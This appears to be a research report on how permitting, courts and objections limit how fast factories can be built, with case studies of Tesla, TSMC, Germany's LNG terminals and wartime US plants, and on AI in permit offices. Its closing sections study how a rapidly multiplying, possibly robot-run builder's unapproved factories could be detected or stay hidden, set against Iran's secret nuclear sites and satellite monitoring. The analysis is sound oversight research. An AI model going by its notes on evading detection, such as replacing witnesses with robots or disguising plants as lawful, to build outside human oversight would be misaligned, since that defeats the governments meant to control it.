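In April 2021, 16 months after applying, Tesla complained to a German court that it still had no timetable for a final permit (electrive, *Tesla unhappy with German permit approval process*, 2021). The factory was almost finished, and Tesla aimed to start production in July (Bloomberg, *Tesla Bemoans ‘Irritating’ Approval Process for Berlin Plant*, 2021). If Tesla could have started then, the wait for the permit delayed production by eight months.

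The factory may have been less ready than this suggests. Officials did not approve construction of the wastewater treatment plant until October 2021, according to electrive's *Brandenburg gigafactory granted two more preliminary approvals* (2021). Tesla could test its machines on up to 2,000 car bodies but could not sell the cars, so it had less chance to find and fix production problems. The Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2021) rejected an application by environmental groups to stop an earlier round of tests.

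Tesla (2022) later told the permit office that quality problems would have prevented regular production in early March 2022 anyway. The company was trying to prove that it had only tested the factory, not secretly operated it, so it had a reason to play down how ready the factory was. In 2021 it had a reason to play up its readiness, because it wanted a faster permit. The true delay probably lies between the two accounts. Parts of the factory began operating on 18 March 2022, and customers received the first cars four days later.

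On the day Tesla got its permit, a court in Frankfurt (Oder) found fault with the state's decision to let the local water utility pump more groundwater. The factory kept its water supply, but the ruling showed that a dispute over someone else's permit could threaten a finished plant.

### The fight over expansion

Tesla applied on 15 March 2023 to expand the factory, hoping to make a million cars a year instead of 500,000 (Tesla, 2023). It also wanted to clear more than 100 hectares of forest beyond the original site for rail tracks, warehouses and other facilities. That land needed a new development plan, which more than 60% of voters rejected in an advisory local referendum in February 2024. Protesters occupied part of the forest. In March, arsonists attacked a power pylon and stopped production for about a week.

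In May, the municipal council approved a smaller plan that spared about half the trees. In July, Tesla received provisional permission to start work, according to DW's *Germany* (2024). It received its first partial permit on 15 October, 19 months after applying. The permit covered another large production hall and changes to existing buildings, according to electrive's *Tesla gets first partial approval for Grünheide expansion* (2024).

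Tesla's original factory went from announcement to first works in only three months, partly because the land already had a suitable land-use plan. When Tesla later needed a new plan, opponents could put pressure on elected councillors instead of having to find a legal fault in a permit.

It is less clear that the delay reduced Tesla's output. Teslarati reported that the factory was making about 250,000 cars a year in 2025, half of what its first permit allowed.

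### Austin and the other causes of delay

Tesla's Texas factory gives some idea of how long its German one might have taken without the German permit procedure. The company built on a former gravel quarry just outside Austin, where fewer rules applied than in the city. Manufacturing Magazine (2021) reported that construction began in August 2020. 42how's *Investment exceeding 1 billion US dollars* (2021) cites a state filing showing that Tesla planned to finish the five main production areas, totaling nearly 4.3 million square feet, by the end of 2021.

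Tesla delivered its first Austin-built cars in April 2022, about two weeks after the first deliveries from Grünheide. Construction at Grünheide had begun only three to six months earlier than in Austin. Blaming German permits for Grünheide being slower than Shanghai therefore doesn't explain why Austin was nearly as slow.

The Austin plant was bigger, and Tesla was introducing a new battery design there that it struggled to mass-produce. Both plants faced shortages of parts during the pandemic. Shanghai, by contrast, started with a version of the Model 3 that Tesla already made in California, and its first phase was simpler. Its crews also worked at a pace that would be hard to match under German or American labour rules.

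### TSMC in Taiwan, Japan and Arizona

TSMC's plants take longer because installing and adjusting the machines is slow after the building is finished. Its plant at Tainan, in southern Taiwan, went from groundbreaking to volume production in a little over two years. The site was in a government science park that already had roads, water and suppliers nearby.

At Kumamoto, construction crews worked around the clock, and TSMC opened the plant in February 2024, 22 months after work began. Volume production started 10 months later. Japan's government had agreed to pay up to 476 billion yen, and TSMC's partner Sony already had a factory next door. The Kumamoto plant makes older types of chip than the other two plants, so its timetable doesn't reflect Japanese procedure alone.

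In Arizona, TSMC took seven months to get land, which it bought at a state auction, and another four to begin construction. In July 2023 it postponed the planned start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying there weren't enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but volume production began in late 2024.

TSMC and the building unions disagreed about the cause of the delay. The unions said local workers had the skills, blamed poor management, and accused the company of using the delay to justify bringing in workers from Taiwan. In January 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, added permits to the company's explanation, saying that every step required one and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He also said TSMC had paid $35 million to help establish 18,000 rules because the local authorities had little experience with such plants.

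TSMC took about 15 months longer to build in Arizona than in Tainan. Permits, inexperienced crews, missing suppliers or all three could explain the difference. Federal review of chip subsidies did not delay the start of construction in Arizona, because TSMC began building 16 months before Congress created the subsidies.

### Why the comparison flatters the procedures

Governments wanted all six plants and helped build most of them. Tesla had the task force in Brandenburg, loans from state-owned banks in China and tax rebates in Texas. Ivan Su, a Morningstar analyst, was surprised by how quickly Chinese officials approved the Shanghai factory. "When they want to, they can push things through very quickly," he told Bloomberg Businessweek. An unknown builder, or one that officials distrusted, would probably wait longer in any of these places.

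All six plants opened, so the comparison also leaves out projects that lost a council vote or could not get power, which are the cases where procedure matters most. Companies usually announce a factory after months of private talks, so counting from the announcement can miss part of the approval process. Tesla announced its Austin factory only after the county had approved its tax deal, which helps explain why work began within weeks.

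### How much of the time procedure explains

The next table gives a low and a high figure for how much sooner each plant could have opened if every decision had been immediate. Tainan is missing because its planning had no clear start.

| Plant | Months from announcement to output | Months due to procedure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | 18 | 2–6 | 11–33% |
| Tesla, Grünheide | 28 | 1–11 | 4–39% |
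| Tesla, Austin | 21 | 0–1 | 0–5% |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | 37 | 1–5 | 3–14% |
| TSMC, Arizona | 54 | 3–26 | 6–48% |

The high figures count all the time before construction began as process time, even though design and purchasing were under way for much of it. For Grünheide, the high figure also includes the eight months between July 2021, when Tesla aimed to start production, and the actual start. For Arizona, it also includes all 15 extra months that construction took compared with Tainan. The low figures are based on the assumption that the companies needed most of the early months to prepare anyway and that the later delays had other causes.

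We estimate that procedure explains 5 to 40% of the time from announcement to first output at favoured plants like these. This range is a judgement based on five plants, not a statistical result. Its upper end is below Arizona's 48% because that figure is based on permits causing the whole difference from Taiwan, while TSMC also blamed a shortage of workers.

Permit procedure would account for a much larger share of the total time for a builder with fast robots. At Grünheide, Tesla built during most of the 26-month procedure, and construction took almost as long. If it had built at its Shanghai pace, the factory would have been ready in February 2021 and then stood idle for 13 months until the permit came. If robots had finished it in three months, it would have stood idle for 22 months, and the procedure would have accounted for about nine-tenths of the total time. A builder copying a settled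 design could shorten that wait by submitting a complete application at the start, which Tesla did not do.

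## Whether waiting slows the hundredth factory as much as the first

If Tesla had applied on the same day to build a hundred copies of its Grünheide plant, and officials had processed the applications in parallel, the 26-month procedure would have delayed the hundredth factory no more than the first.

As Binder's lag equation implies, a wait also costs little if it comes before the builder buys the machines. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and its application, including studies, fees and an option to buy the land, costs $5 million. The builder has only 1% of the factory's price tied up during the wait.

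A long wait therefore need not mean slow growth. For a builder who plans ahead, the number of applications officials can decide in a year matters more. An office that takes three years per application but works on a thousand at a time decides more than 300 a year, while one that takes a month but handles one at a time decides only 12, however early the builder applies.

### Applying years ahead

Suppose a builder has 100 factories, doubles them every year and waits three years for each approval. In three years it must have 800 factories. Any application it files from now on will come too late for those, so it must already have 700 pending. In general, if approval takes L years and N factories are running, the number of pending applications must be

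N × 2^L − N = (2^L − 1) × N

We calculated this ourselves, assuming that officials approve every application and that construction takes no time. The table's last column adds six months of construction after approval.

| Approval time | Pending for each factory running | Pending when 100 are running | With 6 months of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 100 | About 140 |
| 3 years | 7 | 700 | About 990 |
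| 5 years | 31 | 3,100 | About 4,380 |

A builder growing more slowly needs far fewer pending applications. If the number of factories doubles every two years and approval takes three years, the builder needs only 1.8 pending applications for each running factory. If officials refuse half the applications, the builder needs twice as many.

Filing ahead is cheap when approvals take three years, because seven applications at $5 million each cost 7% of the price of a factory. When approvals take five years, the number of applications rises to 31 and the cost to 31% of the price of a factory.

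Some authorities also discourage early filing. A request to connect a factory that the builder can't build for three years looks to a grid operator like the speculative requests that Texas and Britain have been trying to remove. Texas asked large electricity users for $50,000 per megawatt. At that rate, a builder with seven pending 60 MW factories for each one running would tie up $21 million per running factory. Builders can't stockpile every permit either. An American permit for a major source of air pollution generally lapses if the owner doesn't start building within 18 months.

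A lawful builder who files ahead must also reveal how much it plans to grow. Anyone who added up the 700 applications in the example would know the builder meant to grow eightfold in three years. Faster approvals shorten the warning officials get. If approvals took two months, the same builder would need only about 12 pending applications, and officials would learn of its growth only two months ahead.

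The caseload would also outgrow any fixed staff. American federal agencies finish about 127 environmental impact statements a year. A builder that started with one factory and doubled its total every year would have 128 after seven years and add another 128 in the eighth. If each factory needed a full statement, the company would need about as many that year as the agencies now finish for all projects.

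If officials can decide only 100 cases a year, going from 100 factories to 1,000 takes nine years, compared with a little over three if the number doubled every year. Filing earlier makes no difference, because the applications wait longer.

The limit would vary from office to office. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a builder could spread a hundred rezonings across a hundred planning offices. It would have fewer state air agencies and grid operators to choose from. Governments could hire more reviewers and charge the builder for them, but in an office that doubled its staff every year, half the staff would always have less than a year's experience.

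Any single improvement helps for only a limited time. If an office doubles the number of cases it can decide, a builder whose factories double every year will use up the extra capacity in one year. A tenfold increase lasts a little over three years.

### Permits for a standard design

Officials could review a common design once instead of reviewing every copy. The US Army Corps of Engineers already does something similar with nationwide permits for filling small areas of wetland. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the federal government, reports that these permits cover about 55,000 activities a year. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a nationwide permit request and 253 days to process an individual permit.

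A programme of that size would hardly limit a builder, who would run short of power first. If 55,000 factories each drew 60 MW, they would need 3,300 GW, close to China's entire generating capacity. Even an overworked office might not hold up a standard project, because a builder can generally go ahead if the Corps misses its 45-day limit, according to PolicyRisk's *Army Corps Tweaks Permits to Ease Building While Protecting Waters*.

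E&E News' *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* explains that the Corps can work this fast because it reserves nationwide permits for projects with minimal effects and the public can't comment on individual projects. Under the Clean Water Act, the combined effects of all the projects must also be minimal. A few dozen identical factories might meet that condition even if several thousand would not.

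Texas has a standard air permit for concrete batch plants. A standard permit for a factory could cover the parts that are the same in every copy, such as the structure, wiring and furnaces. Officials would still have to look at each site's neighbours, streams and power supply, although later reviews might go faster once they knew the design.

Governments can also review a whole industrial park or special zone in advance, as Chinese cities do with pre-assessed land, so that residents have one chance to object instead of dozens. But a builder that starts with 100 factories and doubles them every year would fill a 100-plot park in the first year and need 200 more plots in the second. The government would also have to find power and water for each new park and persuade the neighbors to accept it.

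A court ruling against a standard factory permit could stop hundreds of sites at once, whereas a lawsuit over an individual permit usually threatens one. In April 2020, for example, a federal judge in Montana hearing a case about the Keystone XL oil pipeline blocked the Corps' nationwide permit for pipelines and other utility lines across the country. The Supreme Court lifted most of that order three months later.

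### AI in the permit office

Seattle ran one of the most careful trials of AI in permitting and published the results in its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. The CivCheck program looks for errors in construction applications so that applicants can fix them before filing. Between March and October 2025, employees of the company that makes it ran real applications for houses and other small residential buildings through the program, and city reviewers checked the results.

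Reviewers had found 90 faults in 29 applications that had already passed the first check for completeness. Seattle set up the program to look for 55 of these faults, and the program found 48. The city then estimated how long approval would have taken if applicants had fixed every fault the program caught. The projected column assumes much broader checks than Seattle tested.

| Median for small housing projects | Actual | With the checks tested | Projected |
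|---|---|---|---|
| Days to pass the completeness check | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Days to pass the full plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Rounds of correction in the plan review | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Plan review improved much less because an average of six teams work on it in parallel, and each round ends only when the slowest team finishes.

The number of correction rounds is a better indicator of how many cases the office could decide. If staff time fell in proportion to that number, the checks Seattle tested would let reviewers handle about 10% more applications. A caseload that doubled every year would grow by that much in under two months. Even the larger gain from the projected version would be used up in about five months.

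The trial could understate how much such a tool would help a builder of identical factories, because the city could set up the checks for one design and reuse them. But a factory is more complicated than a townhouse, and Seattle left out larger buildings because their rules were too complex to automate. By June 2026 the city was not ready to adopt CivCheck fully, according to Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026), although the company said it was working with more than 20 cities.

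Bellevue, near Seattle, uses an AI tool to research answers to questions people ask before applying for permits. Staff estimate that it saved them 152 hours in one month of 2026 (City of Bellevue, 2026), roughly what one full-time employee works in a month.

The British government has reported much larger savings on a narrower task. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes PlanAI, which summarises public comments on local development plans. In its first trial, PlanAI cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more authorities then reported gains of around 90%, but some of them spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool. In Greenwich, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies.

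If reading comments takes a fifth of an officer's time on a case, cutting that reading time by 90% saves 18% of the time spent on each case. The office can then decide about 22% more cases, not ten times as many. If the number of cases doubles every year, it will outgrow that extra capacity in about three and a half months.

There may be more room to speed up federal reviews, because agencies and their consultants spend so much time writing. The US government laboratory PNNL (2026) found that AI agents showed promise in drafting sections of environmental impact statements, but still needed human supervision.

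In all these trials, officials made the final decision, so the number of cases an office could decide still depended on how many officials it had. If a government let AI systems decide routine applications on their own, an office could handle more of them by buying more computing power, and might keep up with the growth in factories. That would require changes to the law, public trust and better software.

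### Objections, votes and lawsuits

Opponents can use AI to create more work for officials. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester. People in local government told him that councils couldn't afford enough staff to deal with the extra complaints and requests.

One determined person can now object to a planning application on a scale that used to take a campaign. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the English Midlands who sent more than 500 emails, apparently all written by AI, against one application for new homes. They included an error-filled 160-page report attacking a 35-page transport statement.

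Councils are starting to respond to AI-written objections. Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* contains instructions for AI systems to read when residents ask for help with an objection. English councils are also due to test a planning tool built by Google, which the Financial Times presented partly as a defence against such objections, according to RICS Land Journal.

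Summarising tools can probably handle large numbers of comments. Greenwich used PlanAI on 3,000 comments, about twice as many as the Manchester application received. An objection that raises a new and plausible legal point is harder to deal with, because an official has to investigate it and a judge may later ask how they did so. If AI makes good objections as easy to write as bad ones, each case could take longer, even in an office with excellent software.

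Local referendums lower the share of applications that succeed, but they don't create a queue, because a hundred towns can vote on the same day. If towns reject three proposals out of four, the builder needs four times as many applications for the same number of factories. A referendum can also shrink a factory without stopping it, as in Grünheide, where the vote against an expansion led the council to approve a smaller plan.

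Lawsuits can stop some factories and delay others, since even a project that wins in court may have to wait for a judge. Courts also have a limited number of judges, so if opponents sued over every factory, the builder could propose factories faster than courts could hear the cases, even after permit offices had caught up.

### Germany's gas terminals

Germany opened its first terminal for importing liquefied natural gas less than ten months after deciding to build it. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced terminals at Brunsbüttel and Wilhelmshaven, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Wilhelmshaven terminal opened on 17 December.

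Parliament passed a special law to speed up the work. LNG Prime's *TES* reports that the lower house voted for it on 19 May and the Federal Council, which represents the states, approved it the next day. It took effect on 1 June. The law (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases*, 2022) required authorities to skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals, their pipelines and their harbour works if a faster approval would help avert a gas crisis. Terminals on land still needed an assessment.

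| Step | Usual rule for a large polluting plant | Floating gas terminals |
|---|---|---|
| Public display of the application | 1 month | 1 week |
| Time to object after the display | 1 month | 1 week |
| Start of work before the permit | Usually after the builder files a complete application | Possible while documents are missing |
| Measures to make up for damage to nature | Officials set them in the permit | Officials can set them up to 2 years later |

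Lawsuits did not automatically stop the work. All of them went straight to the Federal Administrative Court, and its rulings could not be appealed to another German administrative court. Public bodies could also negotiate a contract with a single company if no other could do the job in time. Pollution limits and safety standards mostly stayed in force.

The pipeline shows the law's effect most clearly. Its builder applied on 29 April and had asked for a full environmental assessment. After the law took effect, officials dropped the assessment. They approved the 26-kilometre line on 19 August, 16 weeks after the application.

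The approvals for the terminal came late, after construction had begun. Crews drove the first pile for the jetty on 5 May, nearly four weeks before the law took effect. The state water agency approved the jetty five months after piling began, in NLWKN's *Planfeststellungsbeschluss vom 04.10.2022* (2022). Lower Saxony (2022) dated the terminal's main permit 16 December, the day before the opening.

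Accounts of the total time differ. In OGE's *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022), the companies put it at ten months. Scholz claimed a world record, and the German Federal Government's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed* gives less than 200 days from planning to commissioning. That figure may come from the 199 days between the law taking effect and the opening, but the companies had been preparing applications since March. Wikipedia's *Wilhelmshaven LNG terminal* traces plans for a terminal there back to the mid-2010s.

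The waiver was only part of the reason for the speed. The federal government chartered an existing ship to serve as the terminal, so crews had to build only the jetty and the pipeline. Officials also gave the project extraordinary attention. In a press statement that LNG News (2022) reposted, one of the project's backers thanked them for working day and night for many weeks. An office could not give that much attention to a hundred factories at once.

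### What the waiver required

Buika and Haupt (2026) recall in *Im Schatten der Gasmangellage* that Germans feared factories would shut down and homes would go unheated that winter. The draft law, posted online by the FDP (2022), a governing party, described the waiver as a temporary response to an exceptional situation. Parliament named the sites in the law itself, and after later amendments the list held eleven terminals in five places. Most of the special rules expired on 30 June 2025.

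Opponents argued that the waiver was illegal. Ziehm (2023), in an opinion for the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, wrote that much of the law breached EU law and that early starts could put unlawful structures in place before officials had enough information to judge them. Two months later the Federal Administrative Court upheld the exemption from environmental assessment (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Planfeststellung einer LNG-Anbindungsleitung*, 2023).

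The court's reasons would make such a waiver hard to use for a fast-growing chain of factories. EU law allows countries to exempt a particular project in exceptional cases. The judges accepted the German law because it applied only to listed sites, responded to a threat to the gas supply and required officials to check that each project would help. Officials would therefore have to examine every factory to decide whether they could skip the assessment. The waiver would also require an emergency that robot factories could relieve.

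However, a legal emergency can last a long time. Officials in Lower Saxony were still using the exemption for a second terminal at Wilhelmshaven in May 2024, according to NLWKN's *Vermerk zur Gewährung der Ausnahme* (2024). Once a government had persuaded parliament and the courts, it could keep a favoured building programme going for years.

### American factories in the Second World War

The United States showed in the 1940s that a government could speed up the construction of hundreds of factories at once. In August 1940 it created the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for roughly 2,300 projects, including aircraft, aluminium and synthetic rubber plants. The government usually owned the plants and leased them to private companies.

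Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, was among the largest factories of the Second World War. Work on the site began in spring 1941, and the first complete bomber left the line about 17 months later, in September 1942. Ford didn't reach its target of roughly one bomber an hour until 1944. It had to train workers, find them housing and retool as the design changed, and faster approvals would not have solved those problems.

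Military buyers could negotiate contracts without competitive bids, and the government could take land first and settle the price later. War plants also had first claim on scarce steel and machine tools, so they waited less for equipment as well as for official approval. Officials had far fewer rules to suspend than they would today, since Congress didn't pass NEPA until 1969 and federal air permits came later.

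Politically, the programme needed a threat that most Americans recognised, enormous public spending and a government willing to decide what private industry could build. In April 1942 the War Production Board banned most new construction that it had not authorised, with a $5,000 limit on unauthorised commercial or industrial projects. Companies could build faster than ever under a war contract, but to expand for their own purposes they needed a federal permit that had not existed two years earlier.

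## How an unapproved factory would be noticed

The American wartime ban on unauthorised construction could work only if officials found out what people were building. Finding out can mean that someone sees a building, an authority learns it lacks an approval, or a government understands what it is for, and these may happen years apart.

In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse that should have been empty. The warehouse was visible from the road, and it held an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of dangerous germs. Federal health officials didn't visit until May 2023, and most of the public first heard about the laboratory that July.

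Officials can act against a factory built without approvals even if they don't understand its purpose, because someone who can't tell a robot factory from a drone factory can still check whether it has a building permit. They have no such easy grounds to intervene if the builder has obtained every permit.

### Neighbours, workers and inspectors

Neighbours are likely to notice a large factory first, because construction brings noise, dust and trucks. Building inspectors mostly visit sites whose owners have applied for permits, so they may not know about an unapproved factory until someone complains or, as in Reedley, an inspector happens to pass. Nobody counts the unapproved factories that neighbours miss or tolerate, so it is hard to say how often complaints expose one.

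Workers know more about what happens inside a factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments encourage whistleblowers to report secret data centres. Using robots instead of workers, as in Davidson's secret scenario, would weaken this source of information more than any other. The builder would still deal with people who sold it land, delivered materials or connected its power, but each of them might know very little.

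*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises a similar concern about nuclear weapons. AI may replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design and hide a bomb, leaving fewer who could reveal the programme. It may also help monitors search satellite images and trade data for anything unusual. The paper simulates progress on both sides and finds growing uncertainty about whether monitors would notice a secret programme, so it doesn't show that AI favours concealment.

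### Electricity, suppliers and taxes

A utility knows its large customers but may not tell anyone else about them, and the United States has no equivalent of Shanghai's monthly reports. In early 2024, federal energy statisticians could only estimate that cryptocurrency mines used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. Utilities had figures for their own customers, but nobody had combined them.

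Large electricity customers are few enough to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce a treaty on AI, cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Customers that draw 100 kW are much harder to pick out, because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts.

A factory that makes its own electricity doesn't appear in the utility's records as a large customer. But the pipeline company knows if it burns gas, and solar panels are visible from the air.

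Suppliers' records work well for AI chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

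A robot factory buys steel, motors and machine tools from many more suppliers, so outsiders would find its purchases harder to trace. Purchase records would also become less useful as the group grew, because its factories would make more of their own equipment. The group would probably have to keep buying advanced chips for longer than most other parts, so chip sales might remain a good clue.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes using customs data, which can show imports of important components but not goods that a builder makes or buys within the country. Tax offices also have a reason to look for unrecorded buildings. In 2022 the French tax office announced that software had found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs of nine départements. The pools were already visible from the air, but the tax office found them only when it compared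 the photographs with its records.

### Taiwan's satellite checks

Taiwan's government compares satellite images of its whole territory every two months. According to the National Land Management Agency's *Project History and Background*, software marks places where the shape, texture or colour of the ground has changed. Staff then check these against maps and aerial photographs and report the suspicious ones to the responsible local or national agency, which sends an inspector.

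In 2017 inspectors found violations in 22.3% of the cases they reported on, up from 15.4% in 2013. The agency attributes the increase to more frequent checks and sharper images. Even so, more than three-quarters of the suspicious changes were lawful. The rate doesn't measure how many violations the satellites missed.

Taiwan finds about 400 cases of illegal land use a year, according to *Integrated spatial-temporal data mining for discovering illegal land-use patterns in Taiwan* (Lin and Chen, 2019). The 654 cases in 2015 covered about 7.3 million square metres, an average of 1.1 hectares each. Satellites can therefore find sites no bigger than a modest factory.

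Few of these cases are factories. In one annual report, the National Land Management Agency counted 1,124 changes, about 400 of them illegal. Only four of the 1,124 were in the areas it watches for unregistered factories, and two of those were illegal.

The National Land Management Agency also checks whether owners stay within their permits. In another annual report, it found 64 changes at 416 approved rural developments, and the permits allowed about 92% of those changes. Officials can therefore also notice an owner who gets approval for one building and then adds another.

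Satellite images don't show whether a building is legal. Taiwan publishes the changes it detects as *Land use monitoring change data*, with a note that they are only suspected until someone checks them. Chang and Tseng point out in *Integrating Multi-sensor Satellite Images for Land Change Detection* that change detection can also mistake seasonal crops for construction. It is much better at finding a new building in a field than a change at an already built-up site.

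Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, as they did with xAI's turbines in Memphis. But many lawful factories also give off heat, so heat alone is weak evidence of what a plant makes.

### Whether anyone could hide a large data centre

Researchers have studied hidden data centres far more than hidden factories. The most detailed public search is by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. According to its *Methodology*, staff find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then estimate each site's power and computing capacity from permits, company documents and more images.

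The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so researchers have many months to notice the construction. Epoch AI still misses a lot. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI can overlook obscure sites and those below 100 MW, and can't always tell who is using a data centre.

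The sites in Epoch AI's database hold only about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, partly because the database covers only very large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 500 systems, which covered an estimated 10–20% of all AI supercomputers. Coverage was this low even though most owners weren't trying to hide, and many had announced their plans and filed for permits. A builder who skipped the permits would leave researchers fewer documents to work with.

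The 10 MW threshold comes from a test of a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10 MW or more, enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. They caution that the threshold is based on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

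They are less confident that a data centre would be noticed if a state hid it. They can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, similarly expects monitors to track the few largest data centres much more easily than the top 100 or 1,000 (Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*).

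The imaginary 60 MW plant falls within the uncertain range for data centres, but a factory would be easier to see because it takes up more space. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, while a plant with furnaces, stores of metal and a steady stream of trucks needs far more. The factory's purpose would probably be harder to identify, because a large data centre has unusual cooling equipment while a robot factory may look like any other factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images may not distinguish even data centres from other industrial buildings.

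### Secret nuclear plants in Iran

Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow show how long a determined state can keep a large site secret. The table gives the time from the start of work at each site until the public learned about it.

| Site | Work began | Public exposure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, original plant | About 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | 1–2 years |
| Fordow, first tunnel entrances | 2002 | September 2009 | About 7 years |
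| Fordow, enrichment plant | June 2006 to June 2007 | September 2009 | 2–3 years |
| Natanz, new works | August 2020 | October 2020 | About 2 months |

An Iranian exile group exposed Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak in August 2002. According to Iran Watch, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, then used the group's rough description of the location to search a commercial archive of satellite images. The institute published the first pictures that December and later obtained one taken in February 2002, six months before the exiles named the site.

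The dates for Fordow are less certain because Iran may have begun digging for another purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, dated the first covered tunnel entrances to between 2002 and 2004. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) found no sign of enrichment-plant construction in June 2006 but renewed activity a year later. Iran said it had started the plant in 2007 at an existing military site. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Mossad files show underground Iran nuke facility older than admitted* reports that secret Iranian files suggest the project may go back to 2002.

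The construction start date affected whether Iran had broken the rules. Iran had agreed to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, then withdrew from that commitment in March 2007. If it decided to build after that, it could argue that it had done nothing illegal, although the IAEA rejected the withdrawal. The images narrowed the start of construction to a year that included March 2007, so they didn't show whether it began before or after the withdrawal.

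Seeing Fordow also didn't reveal its purpose. Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) quotes Brannan as saying that Iran's military had hundreds of similar sites. Western intelligence services worked out Fordow's purpose, and American officials said in 2009 that they had known about it for years. The table therefore shows how long the secret was kept from the public, which may be much longer than it was kept from foreign governments.

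Once monitors know about a site, they notice changes quickly. *Satellite Photos Show Construction at Iran Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2020) reported new construction at Natanz about two months after it began. But the purpose of a new building may stay unclear even at a closely watched site. *Satellite images show construction at Iranian nuclear facility* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported construction at Fordow whose purpose was unclear. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA lost access to the sites and had to rely on satellites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* says satellite images left open questions about Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

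The wider nuclear record suggests that intelligence services are more likely than inspectors to notice a secret site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that inspections of declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that intelligence services sometimes alerted the IAEA. It quotes an assessment that these services would probably detect any significant secret plant. However, the record can include only programmes that somebody eventually discovered.

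### Why a private builder differs from Iran

Iran could keep foreign inspectors out of Fordow, and it controlled the police, power companies and customs officers around the site. A private builder normally controls none of these. Satellites can photograph a hostile country without its consent, but aircraft need access to its airspace and power monitoring needs help from its utilities. A government looking for a factory on its own territory can use all three methods and send inspectors inside with a warrant.

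This disadvantage would be much smaller if the builder could hide a factory in a country whose government protected it. Other countries would then face much the same difficulty they had with Iran.

A private builder would also have an advantage over Iran, which foreign intelligence services had strong reasons to search for nuclear plants. Nobody is looking for secret robot factories in Ohio, for example, and many democracies limit spying on their own residents. A government could find a private factory on its own territory more easily than foreign governments found Fordow, but only if someone gave it a reason to look.

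### Small workshops and ordinary-looking plants

Taiwan has tens of thousands of unregistered factories on farmland by official estimates, despite satellite monitoring, and some have operated for decades. Satellite comparisons detect changes, so they miss a workshop that was already there when monitoring began. People who live nearby know about many of these factories. Their survival, like that of China's much larger illegal steel mills, shows that people can see a factory for years without an authority stopping it.

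A plant that looks lawful may also escape attention. An inspector checking wiring and exits could visit one of Davidson's disguised drone factories several times without learning what it was for, and its permits would make it look less suspicious.

### How growth changes the chances

A group that could hide one unapproved factory would find it much harder to hide many. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance each year of noticing something wrong at any one factory. One factory would then have an 82% chance of going unnoticed for ten years. If the group started with one factory and doubled the number every year, outsiders would have a 92% chance of noticing at least one within seven years.

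The table also gives the chances if each factory is ten times harder to notice. Both rates are invented.

| End of year | Factories running that year | Chance someone has noticed, at 2% a year each | Chance at 0.2% a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13% | 1% |
| 5 | 16 | 47% | 6% |
| 7 | 64 | 92% | 22% |
| 9 | 256 | Over 99% | 64% |

If each factory were ten times harder to notice, the group would gain only a little over three years, because the number of factories grows tenfold in that time. The calculation treats each factory's chance of being noticed as independent of the others. In practice, officials who think one factory looks normal may think the same about its copies, so the group could go unnoticed for longer than the table suggests. But if they become suspicious of one, they may look for others like it.

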